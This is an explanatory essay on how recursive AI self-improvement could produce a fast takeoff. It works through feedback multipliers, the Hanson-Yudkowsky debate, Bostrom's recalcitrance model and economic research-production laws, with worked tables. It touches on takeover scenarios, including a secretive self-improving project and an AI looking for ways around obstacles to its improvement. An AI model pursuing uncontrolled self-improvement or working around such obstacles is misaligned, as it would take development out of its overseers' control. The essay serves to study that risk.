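# What a Self-Improving AI Would Have to Optimize to Cause a Fast Takeoff

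## What are a self-improvement takeoff and its feedback multiplier?

A self-improvement takeoff is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems, which speeds up AI progress. Researchers have discussed the possibility since the 1960s, mostly as a thought experiment. It is now also a practical question, because AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and make some of the decisions about the next model.

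Recursive self-improvement is the process behind a takeoff. AI helps build better AI, which then helps with the next round, though humans may still take part. One possible result is a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it within months or a few years. But companies could also use AI to build AI for decades and get steady progress, or a burst that fades.

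Writers disagree about how much "recursive self-improvement" covers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, which the company says has not happened yet. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), in a story on Anthropic, used it for AI merely helping to speed up AI research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also uses it broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fade. The broad meaning is more useful for studying takeoff, because requiring full autonomy would leave out the years in which the feedback might first become strong.

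### Good's argument and its gap

The classic argument for a takeoff comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design even better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

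Good also expected the step from human level to far beyond it to be cheap. A speaker on British television had said that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless because it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good replied, without offering a calculation, that if anyone could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

Even if the machine exists and designs a better one, we can't yet conclude how much better the new machine or its successor will be, because improvements can continue forever and still add up to very little.

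In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He rebuilt Good's argument as a chain of systems in which each creates a successor significantly more intelligent than itself, and found that the chain depends on this thesis. He also described how the thesis might fail. A 10% increase in intelligence might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if that sequence continued forever, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting level, which is too little for an explosion.

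Chalmers found the thesis fairly plausible. He thought that a 10% increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs that improved the next generation by more than 10%. As an example, he said that a modest difference in design ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. This is decent evidence that talent matters a great deal at a given moment, but weaker evidence that the return to talent holds up once a field has used up its easier ideas, which the thesis also requires.

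Self-improvement could also reach a ceiling. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), three years before his famous paper, Good allowed that machines might never get past "fantastically useful" information retrieval and uninspired work, though he thought this unlikely.

### The feedback multiplier

A short series shows the gap in Good's argument precisely. Suppose AI contributes a first gain of 10 units, where a unit is a fixed proportional step, such as a one percent improvement. That gain makes AI better at research, which causes a further gain. If each gain causes another half its size, the gains run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never passes 20. Chalmers' shrinking percentages follow the same pattern. If each gain is instead nine-tenths the size of the last, the total approaches 100. If each is 1.1 times the size of the last, the gains keep getting bigger,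 and the total grows without limit as long as that ratio holds.

The feedback multiplier is the ratio of each gain to the one that caused it, after allowing for research getting harder. If the multiplier is below one, the eventual total is the first gain divided by one minus the multiplier. For example, a first gain of 10 and a multiplier of 0.9 give a total of 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100. If the multiplier is exactly one, every round adds another 10 and progress continues at a constant rate. A nuclear chain reaction follows the same arithmetic, a comparison that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky emphasized.

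| Multiplier | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 | After 25 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 65 | 93 | 99 |
| 1.0 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
| 1.1 | 61 | 159 | 983 | 11,639 |

Multipliers of 0.9 and 1.1 lead to very different results in the long run, but the first few rounds look similar. After three rounds the totals are 27 and 33. This makes it hard to tell from early data whether the real multiplier is above or below one, particularly when the measurements are noisy.

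A feedback multiplier of 0.9 turns an initial gain of 10 into a total gain of 100, so feedback too weak to sustain itself can still multiply the effect of an outside push tenfold.

The multiplier can also change over time. If it holds at 1.1 for ten rounds and then drops to 0.5, the total ends up at about 183, which is finite but far more than a constant 0.5 would have given. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They think spurts are likely because AI will probably help more with some parts of model training than with others, and progress can stall on the parts that get no help.

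The series doesn't specify how long a round takes, which might be a week or ten years. The cycle time is the time it takes for an improvement in AI to lead to better AI research, and the multiplier doesn't determine it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls it generation time. Chalmers gave an extreme case that combines the two. Each machine needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that is 10% more intelligent and runs twice as fast. In outside time, the first round takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many rounds fit into four years. Physics rules out the infinite version, as Chalmers noted, though a process could get very far before it hit a physical limit.

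### Three uses of computing

One improvement in AI can cause another only by affecting the ordinary work of AI development. Much of that work consists of using computer chips, whose computing power the field calls "compute".

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, over a vast amount of data until it performs well. A company does the big, final training run roughly once per model. Running the finished model, called inference, uses compute every time the model answers a question or writes code. Inference includes answering customers' requests and running any AI system that does research. Researchers use experimental compute to test ideas by training many smaller or partial models with different designs and comparing them before committing to an expensive run.

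Experiments and other research can take far more compute than the final training run of a released model. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to other work such as experiments, generating artificial training data and basic research. This estimate covers one company in one year, though Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese developers. The term "training compute" usually refers only to the final run, so it leaves out most of this compute. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, counting experiments, even though its final training run was smaller.

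The distinction matters for feedback because an improvement can reduce the compute needed for one use but not another. A trick that halves the compute needed to run a model lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but it does not necessarily reduce the compute needed for their experiments.

### Pace, automation and acceleration

Fast AI progress, AI doing AI research, and a self-sustaining takeoff are separate things, and any of them can occur without the others. People often take either of the first two as evidence that the third has begun. This confusion dates from the start of the subject. In his 1962 essay, Good predicted an "explosive" development in science, and explained in a note that he meant development far faster than any science had ever seen. His 1965 argument is instead about machines designing machines.

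Progress can be fast simply because the inputs are growing. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Tripling the compute would speed up a lab's work even if AI systems wrote none of its code. Cunningham and colleagues therefore call acceleration self-sustaining only if AI systems are enough to keep progress accelerating without growth in human labor, training compute or any other outside input.

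Full automation of research doesn't guarantee that progress keeps speeding up either. If AI took over every research job at a company tomorrow, the amount of research the company could do would jump, possibly by a huge amount. But if the next improvement makes further ideas harder to find by more than it makes the AI researchers better at finding them, the multiplier is below one and progress slows down again from its new, higher pace. Cunningham and colleagues object to Good's "unquestionably" because diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent the explosion even with machines that design machines. They also distinguish research that AI could automate from research that it has automated, since regulation or slow adoption might keep people in jobs that AI could do as well and as cheaply.

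Partial automation can speed up a process only so much, because the parts that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI did 90% of a project instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old speed, the project would go only ten times faster. Anthropic has already seen a mild case of this, with human review becoming a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code.

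Acceleration can also come before full automation. The multiplier measures how much one improvement adds to the next, and a fixed staff of humans can help use each improvement to produce the next. Anthropic describes a future in which people still choose research directions and judge results while efficiency gains compound, and thinks it is probably heading there. But compounding gains don't necessarily accelerate. At a multiplier of 0.9, each improvement still contributes to the next, but the gains shrink until they run out.

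Self-sustaining acceleration may still be slow. At a multiplier of 1.1 and five years per round, ten rounds take fifty years. Without self-sustaining acceleration, a large first gain followed by rounds of a few weeks at a multiplier of 0.9 could still produce what everyone would recognize as a fast takeoff. Definitions of "intelligence explosion" differ on whether they require self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues use the term to mean capabilities going to infinity in finite time, whereas Muehlhauser (2012) required only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans.

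### A multiplier of what?

The series counted "units" of improvement without saying what was improving. In a real process, what improves is the optimization target, the measure that a self-improving process is set to raise or is selected for raising. A company might instruct an AI system to cut the cost of training. Or developers might give the system no goal and keep whichever changes raise a test score, which makes the score the target.

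In his 1965 argument, Good wrote only of "better" machines. He was more specific in 1962, when he wrote that people would teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Economy and size are different targets, and we have no reason to expect the same multiplier for both.

Chalmers saw that the argument requires only an ability that amplifies itself and goes along with other abilities people care about, not a single quantity called intelligence. An ability amplifies itself if more of it brings at least proportionately more ability to create systems that have it. Programming might qualify. But an explosion in programming ability could leave the ability to solve scientific or social problems far behind if the two are only weakly connected.

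Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chalmers pointed out that for any measure of intelligence on which Good's argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled version on which it fails. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives chess as an example. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo, the standard rating. But Elo is logarithmic, and the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. An abstract score therefore can't show whether progress is accelerating. To determine that, we need to know how much a gain in the score adds to later research, which has to be worked out separately for each of the main candidate targets: efficiency (the same performance from less computing), problem-solving capacity (what an AI can do at all), cycle time, and better chips.

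## What did the early takeoff debate think an AI would improve?

The people who first argued about takeoff speed rarely chose one target from that list. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a shared blog whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Their posts later became *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), and others continued the argument for another decade. The participants mostly wrote about "intelligence" or "optimization power", and they often disagreed about speed because they meant different things by those words.

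### The ability to improve

Yudkowsky thought the important question was whether a process can change its optimizer, the thing that does the improving. Natural selection shapes organisms, but organisms almost never alter how natural selection works, with sex as a rare exception. Human brains produce science and tools, which help produce more science and tools, but brains still have the same basic design as those of the first farmers. In his view, past progress came from accumulating the products of nearly fixed optimizers, whereas an AI that could rewrite all of its own code could also produce a better optimizer. Yudkowsky therefore concluded that past economic growth is a poor guide to how fast such an AI would improve.

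Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that each equal step of improvement might take exponentially more work. He answered that natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors and hadn't needed exponentially more time for each step toward humans. This is some evidence that brains don't get drastically harder to improve between apes and people. But we can't convert the number of hominid generations evolution needed into a number of researchers and computer chips, and Yudkowsky himself called the argument "mere analogic reasoning".

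Hanson replied that the theory should be testable against history. If changes to the optimizer cause the big accelerations, then growth should have jumped most when human culture appeared, and less with writing and science. But the jumps that came with the first humans, farming and industry looked about equally large to him. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Yudkowsky felt that Hanson was reading too much into his theory, and said he hadn't even thought of farming as a major innovation. Three or so events are too few to settle the matter. Hanson's better point was that an AI with access to its own source code would still face the harder problem of knowing which changes would be useful.

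Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) turned the idea into a question about rates of return. An AI project can invest in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, then use the resulting mental work to build bigger, faster or better-designed minds. The decisive quantity is how much additional mental work this produces, which Yudkowsky called the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

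Yudkowsky also defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization means steering the future toward outcomes that rank high in some order of preference, as the chess computer Deep Blue steered games toward winning positions. "Cross-domain" excludes Deep Blue, which could only play chess, and "efficient" separates human engineers from natural selection, which also produces good designs but very slowly. He doubted that this definition would help much with takeoff, because it doesn't correspond closely to anything in the historical record.

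Yudkowsky sketched three cases. In a "fizzle", returns grow only as the logarithm of the work. In base ten, a million units of work would return 6, and reinvesting those 6 would return almost nothing more. In a "combustion", AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its gains at a modest profit, and growth gradually speeds up. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. In an "explosion", an AI gains far more from reinvestment than humans ever could, since we have never been able to enlarge our brains or speed up our neurons.

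Chalmers' proportionality thesis is an assumption about the same returns, and the philosopher David Thorstad considers it undersupported. Chalmers' comparison of Turing with an average person concerns only the quality of what each can design. The thesis also requires the designed system to be a better designer itself, and Turing's computers couldn't design anything.

Thorstad also offers evidence against the thesis. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, exponential growth in hardware has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers in 2022 would have been about 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972.

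Whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale, as with Elo ratings in chess. But another *Summary* of the paper fairly objects that proponents haven't offered a better measure that shows consistent exponential improvement. The hardware evidence makes it less likely that chips alone could drive a takeoff, but it is weaker evidence about algorithms because, as Yudkowsky noted, chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than chess hardware.

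### How far the nuclear pile carries

Yudkowsky illustrated the threshold with the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on December 2, 1942. Whether a reaction sustains itself depends on the multiplication factor k, the average number of new neutrons that result from one neutron. The team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite, six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron count rose and then leveled off, just as gains do when the feedback multiplier is below one. Then Fermi ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches. This raised k to 1.0006, and the count doubled every two minutes until he shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

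About 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. At that k, a doubling takes about 1,155 generations with or without late neutrons, but the late neutrons made the average generation about 1,200 times longer, which gave Fermi time to react.

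An AI can make some gains quickly, by rewriting software or renting more servers, but others have to wait until somebody builds a chip factory. If the multiplier is above one only when gains from new factories are included, the process can go only as fast as the factories are built. In Yudkowsky's explosion, the quick gains alone bring the multiplier above one.

The comparison has limits, and Yudkowsky wrote that he did not intend it as an argument by analogy. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance that the pile would go critical between its 56th and 57th layers, but nobody has a comparable theory of cognitive algorithms. A capable AI might also look for ways around an obstacle, which would raise its multiplier, whereas uranium can't push a control rod back out. Another difference favors the sceptics, because the pile used up almost none of its fuel in 28 minutes, so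 k stayed constant, while research uses up its easier ideas, which can lower the multiplier over time. The pile is therefore useful for explaining what a threshold does, but it isn't evidence about which side of the threshold AI is on.

In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that we should expect takeoff to be gradual. He reasoned that developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so somebody will build an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement before anyone builds one that is great at it. The mediocre one will already be speeding up research and the economy. His test for a gradual takeoff was whether world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

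A standard counterexample is the step from chimpanzees to humans, where a modest change in brains made an enormous difference in power. Christiano answered that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers aim for it and so tend to improve it steadily.

Yudkowsky responded in 2021 that multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are close together but lead to very different results. He accepted that a mediocre self-improver would come first, but said it might come only a month or an hour before a good one. Christiano thought that the multiplier would pass one well before the takeoff, while each step was still slow. They therefore disagreed about how quickly rounds of self-improvement go by when the multiplier is near one, and a smooth path of designs is compatible with either answer. Christiano has turned out to be right about the order of events by a margin of years,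 since AI systems have been contributing to AI research while still worse than people at much of it.

His "slow" takeoff takes only a few years, so the label can mislead. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, lists Bostrom's much wider categories: minutes to days for fast, months or years for moderate, and decades or centuries for slow.

### Many tools instead of one mind

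Hanson saw progress as a web of tools that help improve other tools, and he didn't think any single quantity would compound inside one project. Sometimes a few tools improve each other especially fast, but these "storms" usually run out. By his count, at most three in history were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

To test the idea of a local takeoff, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool. It finds a set of tools that are good at improving one another, keeps the improvements secret, and plans to reveal itself only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, and why a team of AIs should be considered more plausible than UberTool.

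Hanson also had a real example. In 1962 the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team was very good at this, and in 1968 it gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. But by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the tools never seemed to make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson argued that this was because a good tool takes a few key insights plus thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

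Yudkowsky attributed the difference to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Better text editing helps an engineer a little, but the engineer's brain still does most of the thinking. I see no reason to treat Engelbart's failure as evidence that AIs doing research would also fail, since his tools never did the research.

Language models have also weakened Hanson's point about accumulated knowledge, because developers can now train a single system on much of what people have written down. His argument still applies to knowledge that people pick up on the job and don't publish, such as how to run a chip factory.

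### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion* (2014), a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, put the debate into one equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, whether from the system itself, its developers or the rest of the world. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom listed three things to improve: algorithms, content (what the system knows) and hardware. He argued that even if algorithms are hard to improve, the other two might be easy.

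An example shows how much depends on recalcitrance. Suppose an AI starts with an intelligence of 1, does all the work of improving itself, and supplies optimization power equal to its intelligence. The table compares three cases in which recalcitrance starts at 10 and then falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, stays constant, or rises in proportion to intelligence.

| Years | Falling recalcitrance | Constant | Rising |
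|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | infinite | 2.7 | 2 |
| 20 | – | 7.4 | 3 |
| 50 | – | 148 | 6 |

With constant recalcitrance, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling about every seven years in this example. With rising recalcitrance, it gains the same 0.1 every year, because the AI gets better at the work exactly as fast as the work gets harder. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) used a model with rising recalcitrance to argue that there might be no explosion, and wrote that Bostrom hadn't mentioned the possibility. Bostrom had allowed for moderately rising recalcitrance, and thought a fast takeoff could still happen if optimization power grew quickly enough.

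In Bostrom's most dramatic example, recalcitrance falls. He supposed that a constant effort from outside doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, roughly in line with past progress in chips and software. At the "crossover", the system contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone else combined. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months, and capacity grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. But recalcitrance falls in this example because he assumed that constant effort produced the earlier doublings. If the effort was growing, as later estimates of diminishing returns to research imply, recalcitrance fell more slowly or even rose.

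He also expected an AI to find easy gains already available, which he called overhangs. For example, a machine that read as well as a ten-year-old, but far faster, might absorb the Library of Congress within weeks. In the reading group's discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, its organizer Katja Grace asked why such a machine wouldn't already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Developers later did roughly what she described, training language models on vast amounts of internet text when the models were still far below human level at most work. Grace made the same point about cheap hardware, and noted that overhangs are one-off gains.

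Benthall tried to make recalcitrance more concrete by looking at prediction, which most intelligent work requires. A system can make its calculations more accurate only until they are exact, and faster only until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It can't intelligently choose better starting assumptions without evidence, and it has to interact with the world to get better data. Benthall concluded that self-improvement through software alone would eventually reach a limit. These limits are real, but he didn't estimate how far away they are, and an AI could become far better than people at research before it reached any of them.

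### Faster programs and better algorithms

Computer scientists described improvement more exactly. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) distinguished making a program faster by a constant factor from finding an algorithm in a better complexity class, meaning its running time grows more slowly as problems get bigger.

A program that tries every possible subset of 50 items takes about a quadrillion steps. Doubling its speed lets it handle 51 items in the same time. An algorithm whose steps grow only as the cube of the number of items would need 125,000 steps for the original 50. But a problem can go from exponential to polynomial time only once, so a long run of such gains would require new problems to solve. Yampolskiy also warned that constant factors, which theorists ignore, can determine which algorithm is faster in practice.

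He illustrated how self-improvement can stall with a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. An optimizing compiler applied to its own code might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds, because it gets faster without getting better at finding speedups. Yampolskiy reserved "recursive self-improvement" for systems that do get better at improving, and thought this would take new algorithms. He didn't count buying more memory or processors, which is too strict for studying takeoff, because extra computing can support more experiments and more AI researchers, which may lead to the new algorithms.

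A question on the forum LessWrong, *What is being improved in recursive self improvement?*, broke software performance into four factors:

- the efficiency of the most important algorithms
- how well the program fits its hardware, for example in its use of memory
- the speed of the hardware on a single sequence of instructions
- how much of the work can run in parallel, which Amdahl's law limits

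The questioner doubted that a fast takeoff was possible, because programmers had already put great effort into all four factors and it wasn't obvious that many more orders of magnitude of improvement could be found quickly. This is a reasonable objection to expecting an AI to speed up its existing code a millionfold. But all four factors concern how fast a program runs, and the list omits improvement that comes from learning to solve problems the model previously couldn't solve at all.

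*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* gives a longer list, of around 30 levels on which an AI might improve, and reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Returns diminish on each level, but gains across levels may multiply. If every level yielded a 20% gain, the total would be about 237-fold, but at 5% each it would be only about fourfold. Even a 237-fold gain would happen only once unless the improved system could find another round of gains.

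### What nobody had measured

None of these writers had a unit for what was supposed to grow. Benthall pointed out that Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion asked whether a computer that can do twice as many calculations as another in the same time is twice as smart, or smarter by a fixed amount because it can predict the weather a few days further ahead. Another participant suggested measuring productivity instead, since there is at least historical data on it.

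Without units, it was hard to say where the crossover was, and Grace found Bostrom's case too qualitative for this reason. Optimization power rises in many kinds of projects when people get excited about them, and she saw no estimate of how far it would have to rise before one project could rival the rest of the world. The proportionality thesis got even less attention. Chalmers had called it perhaps the most promising place to resist his argument, and in 2012 he was mildly disappointed that none of the 27 commentators had focused on it.

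The debate also paid little attention to time. The delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor show how much the length of a generation matters, yet *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* still described it as a neglected parameter in 2026. Yudkowsky left the return curves as an open problem. He wanted each side to state its curve precisely enough for historical observations to prove it wrong, which would first require choosing a measurable input and output.

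## When does one improvement pay for a larger one?

Economists had already chosen a measurable input and output for technology as a whole. In 1995 Charles Jones published an equation that relates the speed of technological progress to the amount of research and to how far technology has already advanced. He wanted to explain economic growth, but others have since applied his law to computer chips, farming and medicine, and several recent models of an AI takeoff start from it:

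Rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labor, and δ (delta) is a constant that sets each researcher's productivity. In models of AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing it takes to reach a given level of performance. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this avoids the problem of measuring intelligence, but that the models therefore describe an explosion of efficiency and may leave out new abilities.

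### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. But researchers working at the same time repeat each other's work and have to coordinate, so λ is usually lower. At a λ of 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52%.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed staff would improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, efficiency never stops rising, but each doubling lowers a fixed staff's percentage growth rate by 29%, so the next doubling takes 41% longer. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the next three take 5.7, 8 and 11.3 months.

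A growing staff can make up for this. Growth stays steady when λ times the growth rate of labor equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as labor. This ratio is r, the returns to research. With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5, r is 1.2, so efficiency doubles 1.2 times for each doubling of the staff.

Jones already considered a feedback loop in which better technology allowed the population to grow and a larger population supplied more researchers. That loop depends on people having children and educating them, whereas a company can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has a chip to run the copy on.

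### Letting AI supply the labor

Suppose AI systems take over all the research while the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by the research group Forethought, includes a toy model that measures these researchers' progress in papers. The model starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency requires two papers, so it takes two months.

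If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that needs eighteen, two researchers finish the first batch in 3 months and four researchers finish the second in 4.5 months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. But if each doubling needs only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into eight months. The dividing line is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last, because the number of researchers has also doubled.

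Jones's law gives the same result in general. AI labor equals the compute used for research, C, multiplied by efficiency, so we can replace L with C × A. Efficiency now appears in the equation both as the existing technology and as part of the labor:

Rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

Growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, meaning that r = λ/β is larger than one, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, and progress accelerates without any new chips or staff. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows down.

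In this model, r is the feedback multiplier. If λ is again 0.6 and β is 0.5, a 1% gain in efficiency supplies 1% more AI labor, which speeds up research by 0.6%. Each further 1% of efficiency makes research 0.5% harder, so efficiency can rise by another 1.2%, more than the first gain, before the added difficulty cancels the speedup. If β is 0.75 instead, a 1% gain allows only another 0.8%.

### Two worked cases

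With an r of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 7% less time than the last. If the first takes 4 months, the second takes 3.7 and the eleventh takes 2. Infinitely many doublings would take just under 60 months in total, so the model has a singularity, a date at which efficiency becomes infinite, about five years after the start. Physical limits would stop the real process before then.

With a β of 0.75, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last. The table shows how many times more efficient AI becomes in each case, and in a third case where r is exactly one. The first doubling takes 4 months in all three.

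| Years | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 170 | 64 | 29 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 512 | 97 |
| 4 | 12 million | 4,096 | 270 |

Takeoff can be slow even if r is above one. With an r of 1.2, the singularity would be about 60 years away if the first doubling took 4 years instead of 4 months. Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below one. In an example from Forethought, where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, AI software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year before progress slows considerably.

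Efficiency keeps growing even when r is below one, because the AI researchers keep working and producing new gains. A series of shrinking gains with a finite total describes only the consequences of a single gain. If compute grows too, each doubling of it sets off such a series. At an r of 0.8, a doubling of compute directly supports 0.8 doublings of efficiency. Those supply more labor, which supports another 0.64 doublings, then 0.51 and so on, for a total of 4. If compute doubled every two years, efficiency could therefore double every six months, but this growth would fade if the supply of new chips stopped.

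### The same r at different speeds

The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, and their difference determines how sharply. A λ of 0.3 and a β of 0.25 also give an r of 1.2, but each doubling then takes only about 3% less time than the last. If the first doubling still takes 4 months, the singularity is almost ten years away instead of five.

Acceleration can be slower even when r is higher. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, uses default values for software of λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32, which give an r of 1.25. If AI supplied all the labor and the first doubling took 4 months, the singularity would be a little over six years away with these values, later than with an r of 1.2 in the worked case.

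Forethought's calculations of doubling times ignore duplicated effort, which amounts to setting λ to 1. Under that assumption, an r of 1.2 would bring the singularity forward to just over three years. With an r of 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so if the first took a month, the whole infinite series would take less than three months. If AI researchers duplicate each other's work as people do, these dates are too early for any given r.

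The ratio r is much easier to estimate than its two parts, λ and β. *GATE*'s default β comes from dividing an assumed λ by an outside estimate of r. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain why the parts are hard to separate in *Estimating Idea Production*. When research effort and technology both grow steadily, dividing one growth rate by the other gives r, but it can't distinguish a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5 from a λ of 0.3 and a β of 0.25. To separate them, researchers need data in which the growth of effort speeds up or slows down and technology responds.

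Such data can be hard to find. In US productivity statistics, research effort and productivity rose so closely together that Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that adding researchers made no difference. Their result for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, was clearer because its testing effort and efficiency moved less closely together. More testing seemed to speed up Stockfish's progress, which is some support for the law in software. But this evidence comes from one project, and developers may also have tested more when they saw promising ideas.

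The law also rests on more general reasoning. People tend to find the easier ideas first, and a good idea often improves a technology by a percentage rather than by a fixed amount. Forethought adds that in many industries, such as solar panels, each doubling of cumulative production has lowered costs by a fairly steady percentage. But that evidence concerns manufacturing as well as research, and Forethought acknowledges that much of its case for the formula is speculative or indirect. A research staff of AI systems on a fixed set of chips would also be well outside the conditions that produced any of this data.

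### Adding up the loops

So far, we have assumed that AI does all the research and that doubling its efficiency doubles the labor. Cunningham and colleagues drop both assumptions by describing AI development as a network of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in an input. They multiply the elasticities along each feedback loop to find its strength. Then they add the strengths of all the loops that lead from efficiency back to its rate of improvement, and compare the total with one.

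The basic model has two loops. In one, existing efficiency directly affects further discoveries, with a strength of 1 − β in Jones's law. In the other, greater efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. In the first worked case, the direct loop has a strength of 0.5 and the AI loop has a strength of 0.6, for a total of 1.1, so progress accelerates. In the second case, the direct loop has a strength of 0.25 and the AI loop is still 0.6, for a total of 0.85, so progress slows down.

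A rearrangement makes the condition easier to connect with data. Subtract the direct loop from both sides, then divide by what is left on the right, which is β in Jones's law. The condition for acceleration becomes a product of three factors:

Return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to efficiency > 1

The first factor is r. When AI does all the research and labor rises in proportion to efficiency, the other two factors multiply to 1, which leaves the familiar condition that r must exceed 1. When people still do much of the work, a more capable AI adds less to the total research effort, so r may have to be much higher. If the other two factors multiplied to 0.5, for example, r would have to exceed 2.

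This form also removes part of the measurement problem from the early debate. AI capability appears in the middle of the loop, so its units cancel. If researchers squared the capability score, it would respond twice as strongly to efficiency, but research effort would respond half as strongly to the score, so the product would stay the same. Researchers still have to measure how much research improves with capability, which Cunningham and colleagues consider the hardest of the three factors to estimate.

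The three-factor form also assumes that human labor, AI labor and experiments combine into a single quantity of research effort. This assumption makes it possible to use the record of human research to predict what AI research will achieve. The predictions could be wrong if, say, thousands of copies of one AI model duplicate each other's ideas much more than thousands of people do, because λ would then be lower than the value estimated from historical data.

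### Speed without self-amplification

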